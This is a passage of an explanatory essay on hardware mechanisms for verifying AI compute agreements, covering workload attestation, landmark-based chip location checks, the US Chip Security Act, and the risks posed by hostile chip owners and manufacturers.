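The second proposal would be quicker to deploy because it relies on confidential-computing hardware that is already on sale. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing ways to produce a credible record of how a model was trained.

In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data loaded later. The developer gives an auditor detailed logs of everything used in training, and the auditor checks them against the signatures. If the logs match, the auditor has evidence that the logged software processed the logged data in a particular computing environment.

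The auditor sees a lot of private information in this arrangement. Petrie and Aarne suggest that software inside the enclave could eventually check the logs instead and sign a certificate containing only the result. An outside party would then rely on that software as well as the enclave, so flaws in the software would matter more.

The hardware guarantees less here than in flexHEG. It can show that a particular program ran, but a developer can still run a different program outside the enclave. Gloria Z divides the auditor's task into checking that the developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Attestation helps most with checking accuracy, and with checking compliance if someone has reviewed the program. It does little for completeness, because the operator could run a second virtual machine on the same server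 without declaring it.

Even a small gap could be enough to break an agreement. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and supposes that 1% of this capacity goes undeclared:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1% = 10¹⁷ operations a second

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which ran the fellowship that produced Gloria Z's essay, has drafted a treaty with a strict training threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The undeclared capacity would reach that threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months.

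Gloria Z suggests several ways to narrow the gap. Meters could compare a data centre's power use and network traffic with the declared work. An auditor could rerun a random sample of declared workloads in another enclave. An auditor could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on data that should be in its memory. The GPU could not finish in time if that data had been replaced. These checks add evidence from outside the program that attestation measures.

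### The distance to a landmark

Location verification requires much less. US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved chips there through other countries. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if chips could report their location, honest owners could cheaply show that they still have them.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark, a server at a known location. The chip signs its reply with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. This can rule out distant countries but cannot identify the building that houses the chip.

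The landmark times the reply, so the method does not depend on a clock in the chip. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The secure component mainly has to guarantee that the signing key exists in only one chip, since anyone with a copy could reply from a different place.

A location check also does not show what the chip is doing. A chip in a permitted data centre could be training a forbidden model, or a customer in another country could be using the chip over the internet.

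Petrie and colleagues would allow stricter versions in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify that it is near a trusted landmark. In these versions, a software flaw could let a smuggled chip keep running or shut down a legitimate one.

### The Chip Security Act

Location verification is the proposal closest to becoming law. It is part of the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

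Accounts of the vote differ. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, which produces no tally. *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives the result as 42–0, as does CongressDocket, an unofficial site that lists congressional actions. The 42–0 count is probably right, and a voice vote may have come before it.

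In June, Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets these deadlines, counted from the day the law takes effect:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | It publishes draft regulations |
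| One year | It issues the final rule and requires a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sent to or moved within foreign countries |
| Two years, then annually for three years | It assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip, but it does not have to be in the chip. The amendment's definition includes regular audits at the customer's site, replies to a landmark server, and regular attestations from a US-headquartered company or another company that the department considers reliable. "Attestation" here means a company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not an enclave's signed report.

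The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy this text without any secure hardware. The amendment also does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location verification, or a "kill switch" that would disable them. An on-chip location check would probably have to use existing hardware with new firmware or software. Much of the firmware on NVIDIA's GPUs is closed, so outsiders would have difficulty testing it.

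Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's March version for requiring only "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also considers the deadlines far too long. The objection about inspections seems sound, though the Commerce Department could still choose random visits when it writes the rules.

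Others object to putting location checks in chips at all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the checks to the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s with a backdoor for the government. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T revealed a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, and only one commercial phone included the chip. The comparison is imperfect because a chip can answer a landmark without giving anyone access to its data. But the code that answers has to process messages from a network, and a flaw in that code could expose data more valuable than the chip's location.

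Huizenga's amendment partly addresses this concern. The later assessments would have to consider whether a proposed mechanism might introduce new vulnerabilities, how easily somebody could tamper with it, and how much it would cost to defeat it at scale. Testers could help answer all three questions, but the first assessment is not due until two years after the law takes effect. The department would then have up to another two years to require anything stronger.

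The chip industry has given mixed answers about whether the proposed safeguards are feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the report. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

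By November, the Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the Senate's defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. A senior House Republican released the text of the combined defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill requires businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within days. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as a source of the bill's language. The requirements were close to passing but not yet law, and negotiators may have changed details of the June version.

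### An owner who gains from a false report

Confidential computing normally guards against a cloud company or service provider that might cheat its customers to save money, as Gloria Z points out. Under a treaty, the adversary could be a state that wants to train powerful models in secret. That state would have the chips in its own buildings, and might also have intelligence agencies and influence over the companies that make the hardware.

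The owner also has more time to find an attack. Attackers of a phone TA or a cloud enclave usually have limited access to the machine, but a chip under a treaty could stay in the adversary's hands for years, and the adversary could use an attack discovered in the fourth year on hardware designed before the first. TEE.fail showed that physical access is already enough to extract attestation keys from current servers. Petrie and Aarne had earlier judged workload attestation probably insecure against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access, and noted that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated tampering. They think attestation could still work for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be difficult to hide.

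But a single successful attack does less damage to an agreement about compute than to a secret. If a key server accepts one forged report and releases the key to some model weights, the weights are stolen. An owner with the key from one chip can sign false reports only for that chip, provided the verifier keeps a list of the chips and detects when two machines use the same identity. In Gloria Z's data centre, hiding 1% of the capacity requires hiding the work of 100 GPUs for almost four months.

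Tamper-evident enclosures could be useful even if a skilled attacker can open one without leaving a mark. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without detection. Suppose the owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If the damage is visible on every altered chip, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If the owner had altered only one chip, the inspectors would miss it 97% of the time.

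A software flaw, however, can affect every chip of the same model, and an attacker can exploit it without damaging the enclosure. Flaws in the guarantee code are therefore especially dangerous in an agreement about compute, but software tests can find them. The table shows which of the main concerns such tests are relevant to.

| Concern | What a software test could show |
|---|---|
| A malformed message lets the owner take over the guarantee code | Often detectable, if the takeover begins with a crash or breaks a rule that the test checks |
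| The code counts too few operations | Detectable only if the tester knows the correct count, since the code would not crash |
| The attestation report omits a setting that changes what the program does | A crash-based test would miss it; a design review might find it |
| The owner runs undeclared work on another machine | Nothing |
| The owner opens the device and copies its key | Nothing |
| The manufacturer keeps a copy of the key | Nothing |
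| The manufacturer adds a hidden circuit | Usually nothing, unless an input happens to activate it |

Gloria Z reports that Trail of Bits, the security company that audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. If a setting can turn off logging but does not affect the measurement, an operator could produce a valid report from a machine that logs nothing.

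### Distrust of the manufacturer

A country that signs an agreement may distrust the chip's maker as much as the country that owns the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable. China, for example, would have reason to ask whether American chips contain a backdoor, or whether the US government could obtain false reports about American data centres.

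The most direct problem is that the vendors generate or certify each chip's secret key, so they could forge reports just as a thief with a stolen key could. An agreement could require signatures under keys from several parties, so that no single company could forge a report. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives the key from tiny variations in an individual chip, so the manufacturer doesn't have to install one.

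Despite this, Gloria Z finds TEEs promising for AI governance. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller company Tinfoil have published designs that use TEEs to keep users' conversations private. A user's device checks the enclave's report before it sends anything, and an auditor could make nearly the same check. The service could also include logging and safety filters in the attested program, so the auditor could verify that both apply to every request without reading the conversations. Companies that want to sell private AI services have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems that a treaty would raise.

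That argument is strongest for software. Companies that want customers to believe their privacy claims have a reason to publish code and make builds reproducible. They have less reason to defend against a hostile state that owns the machine, because few customers need that protection. Gloria Z names hardware auditability as the biggest problem, since outsiders cannot inspect the design, supply chain and manufacture of current chips. An auditor with access to the factory could help, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

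O'Gara and colleagues put more emphasis on the owner. They list as open challenges tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as well as privacy, differences between chips and networks, cost, and deployment time. Some of these conflict. For example, detailed performance counters would help a verifier compare declared work with actual work, but Gloria Z points to research in which such counters revealed secrets from inside an enclave.

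The two accounts are compatible but call for different remedies. A stronger enclosure protects a chip from its owner but does nothing about a backdoor already in the chip when it was sealed. A public design helps expose backdoors, but an owner with the right equipment could still extract a key. FlexHEG therefore includes both, which is partly why it would take longer than attestation on existing chips.

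### Open designs and finished chips

Trace was valuable on phones because testers had neither the source code nor permission to change the program. They would have both with an open-source guarantee processor, so they could instrument its code, run many copies on ordinary computers, and measure coverage without a trace unit. They could also try to prove that the processor never signs a total lower than the true count.

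Petrie and Aarne mention that NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of its GPU microcontrollers. But those designs are generally proprietary, so another country would have to rely on NVIDIA's account of what the proof covers. With an open design, each country could check the proof for itself.

Neither instrumentation nor a proof about the design can show that the factory built the chip to that design. Trace could help by recording the path the finished chip takes for a given input, which testers could compare with the path the public design predicts. A difference would show that the chip runs other code or skips a check, at least on that input.

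This is a weak defence against a dishonest manufacturer. A hidden circuit could activate only on a signal that no tester sends. The trace unit is part of the chip, so a manufacturer who alters the processor could alter its trace too. Leaving trace enabled on a device that an adversary will hold for years would also create the same weakness that led phone makers to turn it off. If the manufacturer enabled it only on test units, the tested chips would differ from the deployed ones in a setting that matters for security.

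Petrie and Aarne instead suggest three ways to gain confidence in the finished hardware:

- Inspectors could choose chips at random, scan them physically, and compare the scans with the published design.
- The guarantee code could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, and the manufacturer cannot know in advance exactly how each circuit will be used.
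- Each device could contain guarantee processors from several manufacturers, which run the same instructions and compare results. With three, the majority could overrule one that disagrees, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a compromised processor might also be able to sabotage the chip.

The same arithmetic applies to random scans of chips as to random inspections of enclosures. If inspectors scan 300 randomly chosen chips and find no alterations, and a scan would always reveal one, they can be 95% confident that the manufacturer has altered no more than about 1% of the chips.

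The software needs repeated testing even if the hardware is sound. With an update every three months, a chip used for four years would receive 16, and all the parties would have to examine each one before approving it. An urgent security fix would leave them little time, so countries that distrust one another might disagree over whether to install it quickly or test it properly first.

Open designs already exist for some of the necessary parts. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan and Caliptra among the projects that publish designs for security chips, and notes that some open designs are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Testers can examine these designs, unlike those of current GPU security processors, although fabrication remains opaque.

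The nearest existing standard for the enclosure is FIPS 140, the US government's certification for cryptographic hardware, which also evaluates physical defences. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with its highest rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers did break an older IBM one. It is unclear how well the current ones would resist a state. Their makers publish little about how the defences work, probably because secrecy is part of the protection. An international agreement would need an enclosure that both sides can inspect and that stays secure after the side with the chips has studied the plans.
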